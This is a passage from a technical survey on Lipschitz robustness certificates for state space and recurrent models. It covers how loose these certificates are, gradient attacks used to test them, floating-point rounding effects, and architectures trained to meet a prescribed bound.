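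The scan is the weak step in the proof. Cevaal and colleagues rely on a result that its states stay bounded, which supplies $M$ but not a Lipschitz bound on the gap between two runs. For a fixed horizon, such as the 10 steps in their oscillator experiment, a finite Lipschitz constant still exists because the model composes finitely many smooth functions on a bounded set, but that constant could grow with the horizon. Completing the proof for every horizon would require a Lipschitz bound on the state gap, in the version for the released code's input term, since their model uses that term.

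Their design does remove one difficulty of predictive control. They start the hidden state at zero and append the measured state of the physical system to the input at every step, rather than starting the hidden state from that measurement. A measurement error then becomes an input change of the same size at each step, so a certificate that assumes equal starting states covers it.

### Stacking blocks

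As with stacked recurrent layers, the constants of successive blocks multiply. The residual connection adds the unchanged input, whose own constant is 1. A block with constant $L$ therefore becomes a block with constant at most $1+L$, as *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) showed for residual networks. Three blocks with $L=10$ give

$$(1+10)^3=1+3\cdot10+3\cdot100+1000=1331,$$

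compared with 1,000 without residual connections. Each term in the sum counts the routes that pass through none, one, two or three of the blocks. Luo and colleagues prove a general bound that adds up the constants of all routes through a network. They describe multiplying block by block as significantly tighter, but for a chain like this one the two calculations give the same number.

The bound can be loose. If a block computes $-x/2$, its constant is 0.5, so the rule bounds the constant of the sum $x-x/2$ by 1.5, but the actual constant is 0.5. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) notes that a tighter general bound is not easy to find. Without one, even blocks with small constants can give a large bound when stacked. For 64 blocks with $L=0.1$, the bound is $1.1^{64}$, or about 446.

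Lipschitz bounds for transformers can also be very loose. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) first bounds the size of the activations in each layer and then uses those sizes to bound the Lipschitz constants. For a transformer with 145 million parameters that matched the accuracy of an ordinary baseline, the resulting bound was $10^{264}$. The largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so the model was operating far from the worst case.

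Their residual connections already take a weighted average, $\frac{N-1}{N}x+\frac1N\text{block}(x)$, where $N$ is the number of layers. With three blocks, each with Lipschitz constant $L=10$, each weighted connection has constant 4. The product is 64, compared with 1,331 for the plain connection $x+\text{block}(x)$. If $L$ stays at 10, the product never exceeds $e^9$, about 8,100, at any depth. However, the constants of their layers grow with the activations, and a designer has to choose this connection before training.

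### The normalisation at a constant input

The $L$ in these products must be a Lipschitz constant for the map from one block's raw input to the next block's, so it includes the normalisation, which greatly magnifies changes near constant vectors. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) bounds the normalisation's global Euclidean Lipschitz constant by $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the small offset added to the variance.

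At a constant vector, the sup-norm of the derivative is this value times $2(1-1/d)$. For width 64, gain 1 and the common default $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the norm is 623, close to the 653 in Humphries and Midgley's model. On inputs from the data, the norm in their model is at most 3.9.

Normalisation can amplify a small change when the entries of its input are nearly equal. With width 2 and the same $\varepsilon$, changing the raw input from $(1,1)$ to $(1.001,0.999)$ moves the normalised vector from $(0,0)$ to about $(0.30,-0.30)$. The same change at $(2,0)$ has almost no effect. In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) measured this amplification in a small transformer block. Shrinking the spread of the block's input, roughly the standard deviation, raised its local Lipschitz constant from 0.24 to 981, while the constant times the smallest spread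 stayed between 2.2 and 4.2.

A data-free certificate for raw inputs has to cover constant vectors unless someone proves that they cannot occur. Intervals cannot rule them out if the intervals of all coordinates share a common value. For the two blocks with a bounded step size, Humphries and Midgley's bounds are 9.34 million and 6.08 million. Multiplying each by 653 and composing the blocks gives about $2.4\times10^{19}$. The global constant is at least 653, so a complete certificate built this way could not be smaller. Even with 3.9 in place of 653, the product would be about $9\times10^{14}$. Humphries and Midgley do not compose the blocks, and their full model also has a normalisation before the first block and another after the last.

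A certificate can avoid the factor of 653 by covering only inputs with enough spread. If no coordinate moves by more than $\epsilon_0$, the spread falls by at most $\epsilon_0$. For gain 1, a nominal spread of 0.5 and changes of up to 0.01, the Euclidean constant is at most $1/0.49$, or about 2.04. The deployed system would have to check the spread at each normalisation and treat inputs that fail the check as uncertified. In deeper blocks, $\epsilon_0$ is the certified bound on the change from earlier blocks, so a loose bound can reduce the guaranteed spread to zero.

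### From an output bound to a certified radius

Suppose a decision depends on whether the output of the two-channel block exceeds 0.5. With $r$ held at 0.99, the output settles at 0.655, which is 0.155 above the threshold. The certified radius is the largest $\delta$ up to which the bound on the output change stays below 0.155, and it is about 0.0316. Holding $r$ at 0.889 changes the decision, so the smallest change in $r$ that alters the decision is between 0.0316 and 0.101.

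Dividing the lead by a slope computed at a smaller $\delta$ slightly overstates the radius, because the term $e^\rho-1$ grows faster than $\delta$. For a lead of 0.655, dividing by 4.92 gives 0.133, but the certificate holds only up to 0.132. One should therefore check the claimed radius by putting it back into the table.

With several classes, the margin formula for sup-norms applies, and if the scores are linear in the block output, we can again check each competing class more tightly. Let $\Gamma_k$ be the bound on the change in output coordinate $k$. The lead of class $y$ over class $j$ falls by at most $\sum_k|w_{y,k}-w_{j,k}|\,\Gamma_k$, where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the classes' weight vectors. A residual connection adds the change in the block's raw input to each $\Gamma_k$.

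For a trained block, the radius can be too small to be useful. With a bound of 9.34 million, a lead of 1 gives a radius of about $10^{-7}$ at the normalised input and less than $2\times10^{-10}$ at the raw input. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so the raw radius is smaller than the smallest possible change to such an input.

Humphries and Midgley do not certify a released language model. A certificate for one would need the bound for the released input term in every cell and an upper limit on each step size. If the model uses root-mean-square normalisation, the normalised coordinates need not sum to zero, so the input projection's limit becomes $\sqrt d\,\lVert v\rVert_2$, and the most sensitive input is the zero vector. The certificate must then combine the constants from every block, and 24 blocks with $L=10$ already give about $10^{25}$. It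 must also cover the final normalisation and the vocabulary scores, and check the chosen token's margin over every other token. For generated text, that check has to succeed at every token, because one changed token becomes part of the input and can alter everything after it.

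## Measuring how loose a certificate is and checking that it holds

A tiny certified radius can mean that the model is very sensitive or that the certified bound is very loose. Running an attack helps distinguish the two. The looseness ratio is the certified bound divided by the largest change the attack finds.

### Running the comparison

The attack has to search exactly the set that the certificate covers. For Humphries and Midgley's blocks, it may move each coordinate of the normalised input by up to $\delta$ at every step, both runs start from a zero hidden state, and the output is taken before the residual connection. An attack that may change only the last step will probably miss the worst case, and a result above the bound doesn't refute the certificate if the attack may also change the starting state.

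A standard method is sign-gradient ascent:

1. Start from a small random perturbation, because the size of the output change has no useful gradient at zero.
2. Compute the gradient of that size with respect to every perturbed number.
3. Move each number a small step in the direction that increases the change, and clip it to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.
4. Repeat, from several starting points.
5. Run the model on the original and the final perturbed sequence, and measure the change between these two runs.

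Dividing the change by $\delta$ gives a slope, which we compare with the certified bound divided by the same $\delta$. With $W$ for the true worst case, as before, the looseness ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{\text{certified bound}}{\text{change found}}=\frac{\text{certified bound}}{W}\times\frac{W}{\text{change found}}.$$

The ratio of the certified bound to the largest hidden-state change an attack finds depends on both how loose the bound is and how weak the attack is. Suppose the bound is 10 and the true worst case is 8, so the bound is 1.25 times too large. An attack that reaches 7.5 gives a ratio of 1.3, but a weak attack that reaches 0.5 gives a ratio of 20.

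A full search for a data-free certificate has to vary the original sequence as well as the perturbation, as Hamelbeck and Schiffer's did. If the attack only perturbs sequences from a dataset, the ratio also includes the difference between those sequences and the worst possible one.

For a classifier, one can also count the inputs that are neither certified nor successfully attacked. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified 46.1 per cent of the test images for a feed-forward classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Attacks succeeded on at least 33.4 per cent. For the remaining 20.5 per cent, either the certificate was too loose or the attack was too weak.

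### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Suppose an output depends equally on 10,000 input numbers, each of which can move by $\delta$. The worst perturbation moves every number in its harmful direction, so all 10,000 contributions add up. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel and the total is typically about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ contributions, which is 100 times weaker than the worst case. Drawing more samples hardly helps, since the strongest of ten million random perturbations is only about five times as strong as a typical one.

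Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models*, compared perturbations found by gradient search with random noise of the same size, using a small state space model and sequences of 128 steps. The perturbations from gradient search moved the output 11 to 156 times as far. The preprint gives only these ratios, not the output changes themselves, so they are a rough guide at best.

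When Parmar regularised the hidden state, gradient search produced no output change at any of the four perturbation sizes. Parmar takes this as evidence of an effective defence, but the search would also produce no change if the model ignored its input or if the gradients vanished. Researchers should check the experiment before computing a ratio from a result of exactly zero.

### The order book experiments

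Humphries and Midgley trained their models on one day of order book records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The records gave about 4.55 million rows with 43 input features each. The model uses 100 consecutive market events to predict the price change over the next 100. It has two Mamba blocks, with the component sizes given in the previous section.

They trained it twice with a zero-order hold, once with the step size bounded between 0.001 and 0.1 and once with Mamba's softplus rule. On later data from the same day, the bounded model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual returns (95 per cent interval 0.075 to 0.197), so it had some predictive skill. One training run per version is too few to tell which step-size rule is better.

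The table gives the certified slope of each block. The last two columns show how much larger the certificate becomes if each cell uses an additive bound on the change in step size, like the one in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*.

| Model and block | Certified slope | Additive bound without a floor, 5,000 steps | Additive bound with the proven floor, long-run limit |
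|---|---|---|---|
| bounded, first | 9.34 million | 539 times larger | 23.1 times larger |
| bounded, second | 6.08 million | 538 times larger | 22.4 times larger |
| softplus, first | 18.5 million | 19,500 times larger | $2.1\times10^{19}$ times larger |
| softplus, second | 14.6 million | 19,700 times larger | $2.8\times10^{15}$ times larger |

On the bounded model, the additive certificate is smaller for the first 8 steps. Without a floor, the additive bound keeps growing, so the factor of about 540 at 5,000 steps depends on the chosen length. The bounded model has a useful floor, so the factor of 22 or 23 is the fairer comparison there. On the softplus model, the additive certificate is larger at every length, and the floor is far too small to help.

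To see how far these certified slopes are from real behaviour, Humphries and Midgley attacked every block on four held-out windows at each of four lengths (10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 steps). At $\delta=10^{-6}$, the certified slopes were 306,000 to 3.23 million times the slopes the attacks found. For the first block of the bounded model, which has a certified slope of 9.34 million, this implies an attack slope between about 3 and 31.

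Between 10 and 5,000 steps, the attack slope rose by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3, while the additive bound without a floor rose by a factor of at least 445. Part of the slope's increase comes from longer sequences having more positions at which the output could change. At the last position alone, the slope rose by a factor of 1.06 to 2.3. The measured sensitivity therefore depends only weakly on length, as one would expect if a single bound could hold at every length. However, the sample is small, with four windows from a single day.

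### Where the slack arises

To locate the slack, Humphries and Midgley applied random perturbations to the block's input and recorded the largest change at each stage. They then divided each stage's certified bound by this change. Dividing each stage's ratio by the previous stage's gives the factor that stage contributes to the slack.

| After this stage | Ratio, first block of the bounded model | Factor for the stage | Range over all four blocks |
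|---|---|---|---|
| Scan input $u$ | 8.2 | | |
| Input coefficient $B$ | 134 | 16 | |
| Equilibrium | 537 | 4 | 4 to 7 |
| Hidden state | 15,400 | 29 | 18 to 39 |
| Readout | 324,000 | 21 | 14 to 29 |
| Gate and output projection | 46.5 million | 144 | 98 to 147 |

The gate and output projection have the largest factor in every block. The certificate uses the largest possible gate and readout in each of the 128 channels, then adds the channels' changes as if they all had the same sign. If 128 equal changes had random signs, their sum would typically be about 11 times a single change rather than 128 times, so assuming matching signs could alone account for a factor of about 11.

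The scan contributes less to the looseness, and a sharper theorem for the single cell would barely reduce that contribution. For small changes, the existing theorem is within a factor of about 2 of the best bound possible from its three inputs. The rest of the scan's factor must come from those inputs, mainly because $M$ is much larger than the states that occur, and from the weakness of random perturbations.

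At the output, the ratio is 46.5 million for random perturbations and at most 3.23 million for gradient attacks, so the attacks moved the output at least 14 times as far. The stage factors therefore help in deciding which stage to tighten first, but they don't reliably measure how loose each stage is. A gradient search aimed at each stage would give better measurements.

### The local certificate

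Most of the looseness disappears when the certificate has to hold only around one known sequence. Humphries and Midgley propagate the perturbation through the same stages but use the values the model computes for that sequence. In the scan, the actual distance between the hidden state and its equilibrium replaces the worst case of $2M$. If $M$ is 50 and the state is 0.2 from its equilibrium, the contribution from a changed step size is 500 times smaller. For perturbations up to $10^{-4}$, the local bound was at most 12.7 times the attack slope.

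This result also limits how much weak attacks can contribute to the data-free ratio. On the tested windows, the true slope lies between the attack slope and the local bound, so the attacks underestimated it by a factor of at most 12.7. The data-free certificate is therefore at least 24,000 times the true worst case on those windows (306,000 / 12.7). Other inputs might come much closer to the certificate. Humphries and Midgley attribute most of the slack to worst cases over the intervals, but their attacks searched only around market data, so nobody knows whether any input comes near those worst cases.

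For a known sequence, measuring step-size changes logarithmically gives almost no advantage. Once we know the actual step size, an absolute limit on its change implies a relative one and vice versa. When Humphries and Midgley dropped the logarithmic limit, their local bound changed by at most 0.034 per cent. The theorem's advantage is limited to certificates that must cover every input.

The local bound is tighter, but it gives no guarantee in advance because it can only be calculated once the input sequence is known. A system could calculate it alongside the model and flag predictions whose bound is too large, but there is no guarantee before deployment that flags will be rare. The local bound also doesn't limit the effect of an adversary who chooses the whole sequence instead of altering a given one.

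### What a slope of 9.34 million allows

Suppose a user of the bounded model's first block can accept an output change of 0.01. The data-free certificate then allows each normalised input coordinate to change by

$$\frac{0.01}{9.34\times10^{6}}\approx1.07\times10^{-9}.$$

This is 56 times smaller than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1, a typical size for a normalised coordinate. It therefore cannot cover even the smallest possible change to such a coordinate, and is useless as a tolerance for sensor noise or adversarial perturbations.

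The attack slopes suggest that it would take an input change of roughly 0.0003 to 0.003 to move the output by 0.01, if the slope stays the same at that size. The true tolerance could therefore be as much as a million times larger than the certified one. Around the tested windows, the local bound guarantees a tolerance of at least about 0.000026, about 24,000 times the data-free value. The data-free figure still establishes that the sensitivity has a finite limit, which is the same after 5,000 steps as after 10.

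### Rounding in the deployed model

All of these bounds assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed model rounds after almost every operation. Rounding can turn nearly identical inputs into different outputs. For example, rounding to two decimals turns 0.00499 into 0.00 and 0.00501 into 0.01, and the results still differ by 0.01 when the inputs move closer to 0.005 from either side. The function the model computes therefore has no useful Lipschitz constant, and a certificate for it needs a separate term for rounding error.

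The slack in a loose certificate does not always absorb rounding error. Murray tested this on image classifiers, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, and found false certificates at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic, and between roughly 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. A search around ordinary test images found no false certificates at the much larger radii that people normally certify.

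Murray then altered a classifier of handwritten digits by adding a bias of one million to every unit of the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. The two nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius of 0.3. However, 24 of the approved images had another image within that radius that the model classified differently. Biases don't affect a Lipschitz constant, so a certificate based only on that constant cannot reveal the alteration.

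Murray's remedy is to subtract the rounding errors from the margin. For each rival class, the check is

$$\hat m - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{original}}+E_{\text{nearby}})>0,$$

where $\hat m$ is the computed margin, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin and $\varepsilon$ is the radius. The last two terms bound the rounding error in the margin at the original input and at every input within the radius. On the digit classifier, the certified share fell only from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent, and comparing the 32-bit run with a 64-bit run brought it back up to 33.0. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. The proofs cover feed-forward networks with activations that do not round, such as ReLU, so they do not apply to tanh networks or to Mamba.

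**Rounding in a scan.** In a recurrent model, each step's rounding error enters the hidden state and fades only as fast as the state forgets. If rounding adds at most $\nu$ per step and no transition exceeds $\bar a<1$, the geometric sum limits the accumulated error of one run to $\nu/(1-\bar a)$. With $E$ for the certified gap between two runs from the same state, the computed gap satisfies

$$|\hat h_t-\hat h_t'|\le E+\frac{2\nu}{1-\bar a}.$$

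For the bounded model, $1/(1-\bar a)$ is about 1,100, and Humphries and Midgley estimate that a run in 32-bit arithmetic accumulates an error of at most about $0.0002M$. At $\delta=10^{-6}$, the estimated error for two runs exceeds the certified gap in 49 per cent of the cells in one block and 61 per cent in the other. The actual error may be smaller because errors can cancel, but the certificate does not cover the 32-bit computation unless it includes an extra term for this error.

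Unlike $E$, the rounding term does not shrink with the perturbation. In a cell where the two are equal at $\delta=10^{-6}$, rounding adds 10 per cent to the bound at $10^{-5}$, but at $10^{-9}$ it is 1,000 times larger than $E$. The tolerance of $1.07\times10^{-9}$ is therefore meaningless for a 32-bit scan. The rounding term also makes a floor on the step size necessary again. With the softplus model's floor, $1/(1-\bar a)$ is about $10^{21}$, so the theorem gives a bound without a useful floor only in exact arithmetic.

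The bfloat16 format, which many systems use to save memory, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so any transition above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, including the 0.999 transitions of the bounded model's slowest cells. The softplus model's transitions can round to 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic, because its $\lambda\Delta$ could be as small as $10^{-21}$.

The update is then no longer a weighted average. Suppose the program rounds a transition of 0.999 to 1 but keeps the input weight of 0.001 and stores the hidden state in higher precision. With the equilibrium held at $M$, the state rises by $0.001M$ at every step and reaches $3M$ after 3,000 steps, although the invariant bounds it by $M$. An existing gap between two runs also never decays. Storing the transition in a more precise format removes the problem for the bounded model.

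### Rounding in the certifier

The program that computes the certificate also rounds, so it can return a bound slightly below the one the proof supports. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked random linear classifiers, whose certified radius has an exact formula. Computing that formula in floating-point arithmetic sometimes gave a radius that was too large, and inputs just inside it had a different label. As the input dimension grew, the attack's success rate levelled off at around 50 per cent when they also measured the perturbation's size in floating-point arithmetic. The rate was around 5 per cent when they used a guaranteed upper bound on that size.

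The reliable way to handle rounding error is outward rounding, in which the program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up after each operation, so the interval always contains the exact result. With this change, Jin and colleagues' attacks on the random linear classifiers no longer succeeded. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unsound because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier whose computed radius was too large by as much as about 1,000.

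Humphries and Midgley do not round outward. They compute their intervals in 32-bit arithmetic, with a relative error of about $10^{-7}$ per operation, and the remaining steps in 64-bit. Such small errors would matter only if some input came very close to the bound, but strictly speaking, their published slopes are estimates of proven bounds. Their calculation is mostly sums and products, so adding outward rounding should be easy. Outward rounding would be more urgent for a tight method such as RNN-SDP, which leaves little slack for rounding error.

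Spectral norms need extra care because programs compute them iteratively. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each step then replaces the current matrix $A$ with $A^\top A$, whose spectral norm is the square of $A$'s, and takes a root of the new Frobenius norm to undo the squaring. For the diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.9, the successive bounds are 1.030, 0.921 and 0.901. In exact arithmetic, the bound is still valid if the iteration stops early, though looser. Murray runs the iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on its rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 classifier, while exact arithmetic had taken tens of hours.

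### Signs of a faulty certificate

An attack that exceeds the bound refutes the certificate if the perturbation lies in the certified set, so one should measure the perturbation's size with upward rounding. The next step is to rerun the original and perturbed inputs in higher precision. If the excess remains, the proof or its implementation is wrong. If it disappears, the certificate may hold in exact arithmetic but does not hold for the deployed model. Finding no such attack is weaker evidence, because attacks can miss violations that depend on tiny numerical differences. Jin and colleagues found that ordinary gradient attacks missed violations that depend on the thirteenth decimal, so they had to search neighbouring floating-point numbers as well.

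**A gradient gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.** When the output has one coordinate and input changes are measured in the sup norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries at any allowed input is at most the true constant. A single backward pass computes this sum. For a data-free certificate, unusual inputs are worth trying too, since the model may be most sensitive far from the data.

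**The certifier fails on a model with a known answer.** A fixed cell with a zero-order hold has a long-run gain of exactly $1/\lambda$, so a certifier that returns a smaller bound, such as $0.9/\lambda$, is wrong. For a selective cell, the pair of runs from the first section is a good test because only the step size differs and the gap is 0.086. A certifier that returns zero for them has treated the step size as fixed.

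If a certificate gives the same bound for 64-bit arithmetic and bfloat16, it has no term for rounding error, so it applies to the exact equations and not to a program that runs them in either format.

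## Training a model to meet a bound

If a model is certified only after training, its weights may give bounds too large to use, as they did in Humphries and Midgley's blocks. The alternative is to choose the bound first and train the model to meet it.

For the cell $h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+x_t$, keeping the long-run gain $1/(1-a)$ to at most 20 requires $a\le 0.95$. Suppose the training loss is $(a-1.2)^2$, which is smallest at $a=1.2$, where the cell is unstable. Writing $a=0.95\tanh\theta$ and training $\theta$ guarantees the limit, because every value of $\theta$ satisfies it. A projection lets the optimiser take an ordinary step, then resets $a$ to 0.95 if it has exceeded that value. A penalty adds a term such as $\mu\max(0,a-0.95)^2$ to the loss, so training settles between 0.95 and 1.2. At $\mu=10$ it ends at $a=0.973$, with a gain of 37, and at $\mu=1$ it ends at $a=1.075$, where no finite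 gain exists.

The same options exist for weight matrices. Brau and colleagues describe a penalty on $\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert_F^2$, which pulls $W$ towards the orthogonal matrices, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns a singular value $s$ into $s\,(1+\tfrac12(1-s^2))$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one step, 0.87 after two and 0.98 after three. Repeating this step is also a standard algorithm for projecting onto the orthogonal matrices. Running it to convergence after every weight update takes too much computation, so in practice people stop after a few steps and lose the strict guarantee.

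A model trained with a penalty can still be certified by a separate check afterward, as Hamelbeck and Schiffer's tank networks were. Adversarial training, which Anand and Pappas used for their forecaster, also encourages robustness without guaranteeing it, because it trains only against the perturbations that an attack finds.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

The Decoupled-Gate Network is stable by construction, but its bound can be very large. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, let the designer choose the Lipschitz constant. Leaving out the biases, their model is

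$$h_{t+1}=Ah_t+B_1w_t+B_2x_t,\qquad w_t=\sigma(C_1h_t+D_{11}w_t+D_{12}x_t),$$

with output $y_t=C_2h_t+D_{21}w_t+D_{22}x_t$. The activation $\sigma$ has slopes between 0 and 1. The vector $w_t$ appears on both sides of its equation, so the model generally has to solve for it at every step. If $D_{11}$ has entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the model can compute them in order.

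For two runs, let $e_t$, $p_t$, $d_t$ and $r_t$ be the differences in $h_t$, $w_t$, $x_t$ and $y_t$. The proof uses the same quadratic constraint on the activation as RNN-SDP, together with a weighted norm of the state gap. It requires a positive definite $P$ and a diagonal $\Lambda$ with positive entries such that

$$e_{t+1}^\top Pe_{t+1}-e_t^\top Pe_t+\tfrac1\gamma\lVert r_t\rVert^2-\gamma\lVert d_t\rVert^2+2p_t^\top\Lambda\,(C_1e_t+D_{11}p_t+D_{12}d_t-p_t)<0$$

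for all $e_t$, $p_t$ and $d_t$ that are not all zero. As with RNN-SDP, the last term is non-negative for real runs, so the rest must be negative. Summing over the steps, as with the bounded real lemma, then shows that two runs from the same state satisfy $\sum_t\lVert r_t\rVert^2\le\gamma^2\sum_t\lVert d_t\rVert^2$ at every length.

Checking this inequality for fixed weights is a convex problem. Training is harder because the weights, $P$ and $\Lambda$ multiply one another. Revay and colleagues remove the products by rescaling the equations, for example writing $Eh_{t+1}=Fh_t+\dots$ with a trainable matrix $E$. The condition for contraction then says that a symmetric matrix $H$, built from the new parameters, is positive definite. Any matrix of the form

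$$H=X^\top X+\epsilon I,\qquad \epsilon>0,$$

is positive definite. So they train $X$ without constraints, compute $H$ and read the model's weights off its blocks. To impose a chosen $\gamma$ as well, they add terms to $H$ that depend on $\gamma$ and on the input and output matrices.

A linear cell with one coordinate shows why this works. Here $H$ is a two-by-two matrix, and the construction gives

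$$a=\frac FE=\frac{2H_{12}}{H_{11}+H_{22}}.$$

Because $H$ is positive definite, $|H_{12}|<\sqrt{H_{11}H_{22}}$, which is at most the average of $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$. Hence $|a|<1$ for every $X$. When $\epsilon$ is negligible, $a$ is 0.67 if $X$ has rows $(1,2)$ and $(0,1)$, and 0.99995 if it has rows $(10,10)$ and $(0,0.1)$.

Revay and colleagues tested the model on vibration measurements from an F-16 aircraft, where a shaker mounted on the wing excites the structure and three accelerometers record the response. They trained networks with about 118,000 parameters under different bounds, then searched for the largest sensitivity by gradient ascent. These are the results for the version that needs no equation solving:

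| Prescribed bound | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sensitivity found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Test error (per cent) | 30.0 | 25.7 | 20.1 | 18.5 | 17.2 | 16.2 |

The looseness ratio is about 1.1 at a bound of 10 and 1.65 at 100, so the certificates are tight, especially at 10, where the bound restricts the model most. But lowering the bound from 100 to 10 raised the error from 17.2 to 30.0 per cent. The network in the column without a prescribed bound is still contracting, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant. Ordinary recurrent networks were typically about ten times as sensitive as the equilibrium networks on this dataset and about a hundred times as sensitive on a second benchmark.

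### State space models with a prescribed gain

Recurrent equilibrium networks are slow on long sequences because each step depends on the previous hidden state. A linear recurrence can be computed with a parallel scan, an algorithm that combines many steps at once. Two related designs therefore put the constraint on the linear part of a state space model.

*L2RU* builds each layer from a fixed linear system, a nonlinearity with a known Lipschitz constant and a residual connection. Its parametrisation turns unconstrained numbers into matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ that satisfy the bounded real lemma for a chosen $\gamma$. If the linear system's input, state and output are the same size, the parametrisation can represent almost every system that meets the bound, so it loses almost no accuracy within a layer. A second version allows different sizes and runs faster, but it excludes some systems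 that meet the bound.

*L2RU* defines its bound by $\lVert f(x)\rVert\le\gamma\lVert x\rVert$, which limits the size of the output relative to the input. In general, this does not bound the difference between the outputs of two runs. For example, the function $x\sin(x^2)$ has a gain of 1, but its slope is unbounded. In *L2RU*, the same $\gamma$ also bounds differences between runs, because the linear parts map a difference between inputs to the difference between their outputs, and the nonlinearities have Lipschitz constants.

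The construction divides by the spectral norm of a matrix. *L2RU* mentions power iteration as a way to estimate this norm with less computation, but the estimate can be too low, and the resulting system can then violate the bound. Dividing by the Frobenius norm instead is safe but excludes some valid systems.

In *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) generalise the design, reduce the computation it needs and use it for controllers. By the small-gain theorem, a feedback loop is stable if the controller's gain times the gain of the controlled system is below 1. For a system with gain 4, any controller with a gain below 0.25 keeps the loop stable, so a controller held to that bound can be trained on any objective without destabilising the loop, even during training. They demonstrate this on mobile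 robots that keep a formation while avoiding obstacles and one another. The guarantee fails if the system's gain is underestimated. If the true gain is 5, the theorem no longer proves that the loop is stable with a controller of gain 0.24.

Both designs still multiply the layers' constants to get the overall bound. With four residual layers and an overall limit of 10, each layer's constant may be at most $10^{1/4}\approx1.78$, which leaves 0.78 for the part beside the residual connection. To meet a limit of 0.25, the linear maps before and after the layers must shrink the perturbation, because the bound for a residual layer is never below 1.

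### Passing a metric between layers

Requiring the product of the layer constants to meet the overall limit rules out some models that do meet it. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two coordinates by 2 and 0.5 and the second multiplies them by 0.5 and 2, with tanh after each. Both layers have constant 2, so the product is 4, although their composition has constant 1. If we measure a change $v$ in the signal between the layers by $\tfrac14v_1^2+4v_2^2$, neither layer increases the measured size, and the certified constant is 1.

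Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, build this into training. They stack linear state space layers, each followed by an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, without residual connections. Layer $\ell$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_t r_t^\top Q_\ell\,r_t\;\le\;\sum_t d_t^\top Q_{\ell-1}\,d_t,$$

where $d_t$ and $r_t$ are the differences at its input and output. The matrix $Q_\ell$ that measures one layer's output also measures the next layer's input, so the inequalities chain together. With $Q_0=\rho^2I$ and the identity at the last layer, the whole network has Lipschitz constant at most $\rho$. The intermediate $Q_\ell$ are trainable, so the network can learn which directions need room.

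An activation can increase a norm that mixes coordinates, so $Q_\ell$ cannot be arbitrary. The proof requires a diagonal matrix $V$ for which $2V-Q_\ell$ is positive definite. For such a $V$, the layer's condition holds exactly when a matrix $M$, which contains rescaled versions of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, has spectral norm at most 1.

Yoshino and colleagues obtain such an $M$ from a generalised Cayley transform,

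$$M=(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z),\qquad Z=K+Y,$$

where $K^\top=-K$ and $Y$ has no negative eigenvalue. Both are easy to produce from unconstrained matrices, as $\Psi-\Psi^\top$ and $\Phi\Phi^\top$. To see that $M$ never lengthens a vector, write the vector as $(I+Z)v$. Then $M$ maps it to $(I-Z)v$, and

$$\lVert(I+Z)v\rVert^2-\lVert(I-Z)v\rVert^2=4v^\top Zv=4v^\top Yv\ge0.$$

When $Y=0$, the matrix $M$ preserves all lengths, and a positive $Y$ lets it shrink vectors in some directions. The last step undoes the rescaling, which brings $Q_{\ell-1}$ into the layer's input matrices.

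In the first experiment, with a prescribed bound of 1, a gradient search over both weights and inputs found Jacobian norms between 0.996 and 1.000 for networks of one to eight layers. Some networks in the family therefore come very close to the bound, but the result does not establish that the bound is tight for a network trained on data.

The second experiment trained networks to imitate $s_t=\alpha s_{t-1}+u_t$ with output $\tanh(s_t)$ over 100 steps, and compared them with LipKernel, a convolutional network with a similar guarantee. The prescribed bound was 10 throughout.

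| $\alpha$ | Lipschitz constant of the target | Constant observed in LipSSM | LipSSM error | Best LipKernel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.0006 | 0.175 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.0031 | 0.430 |

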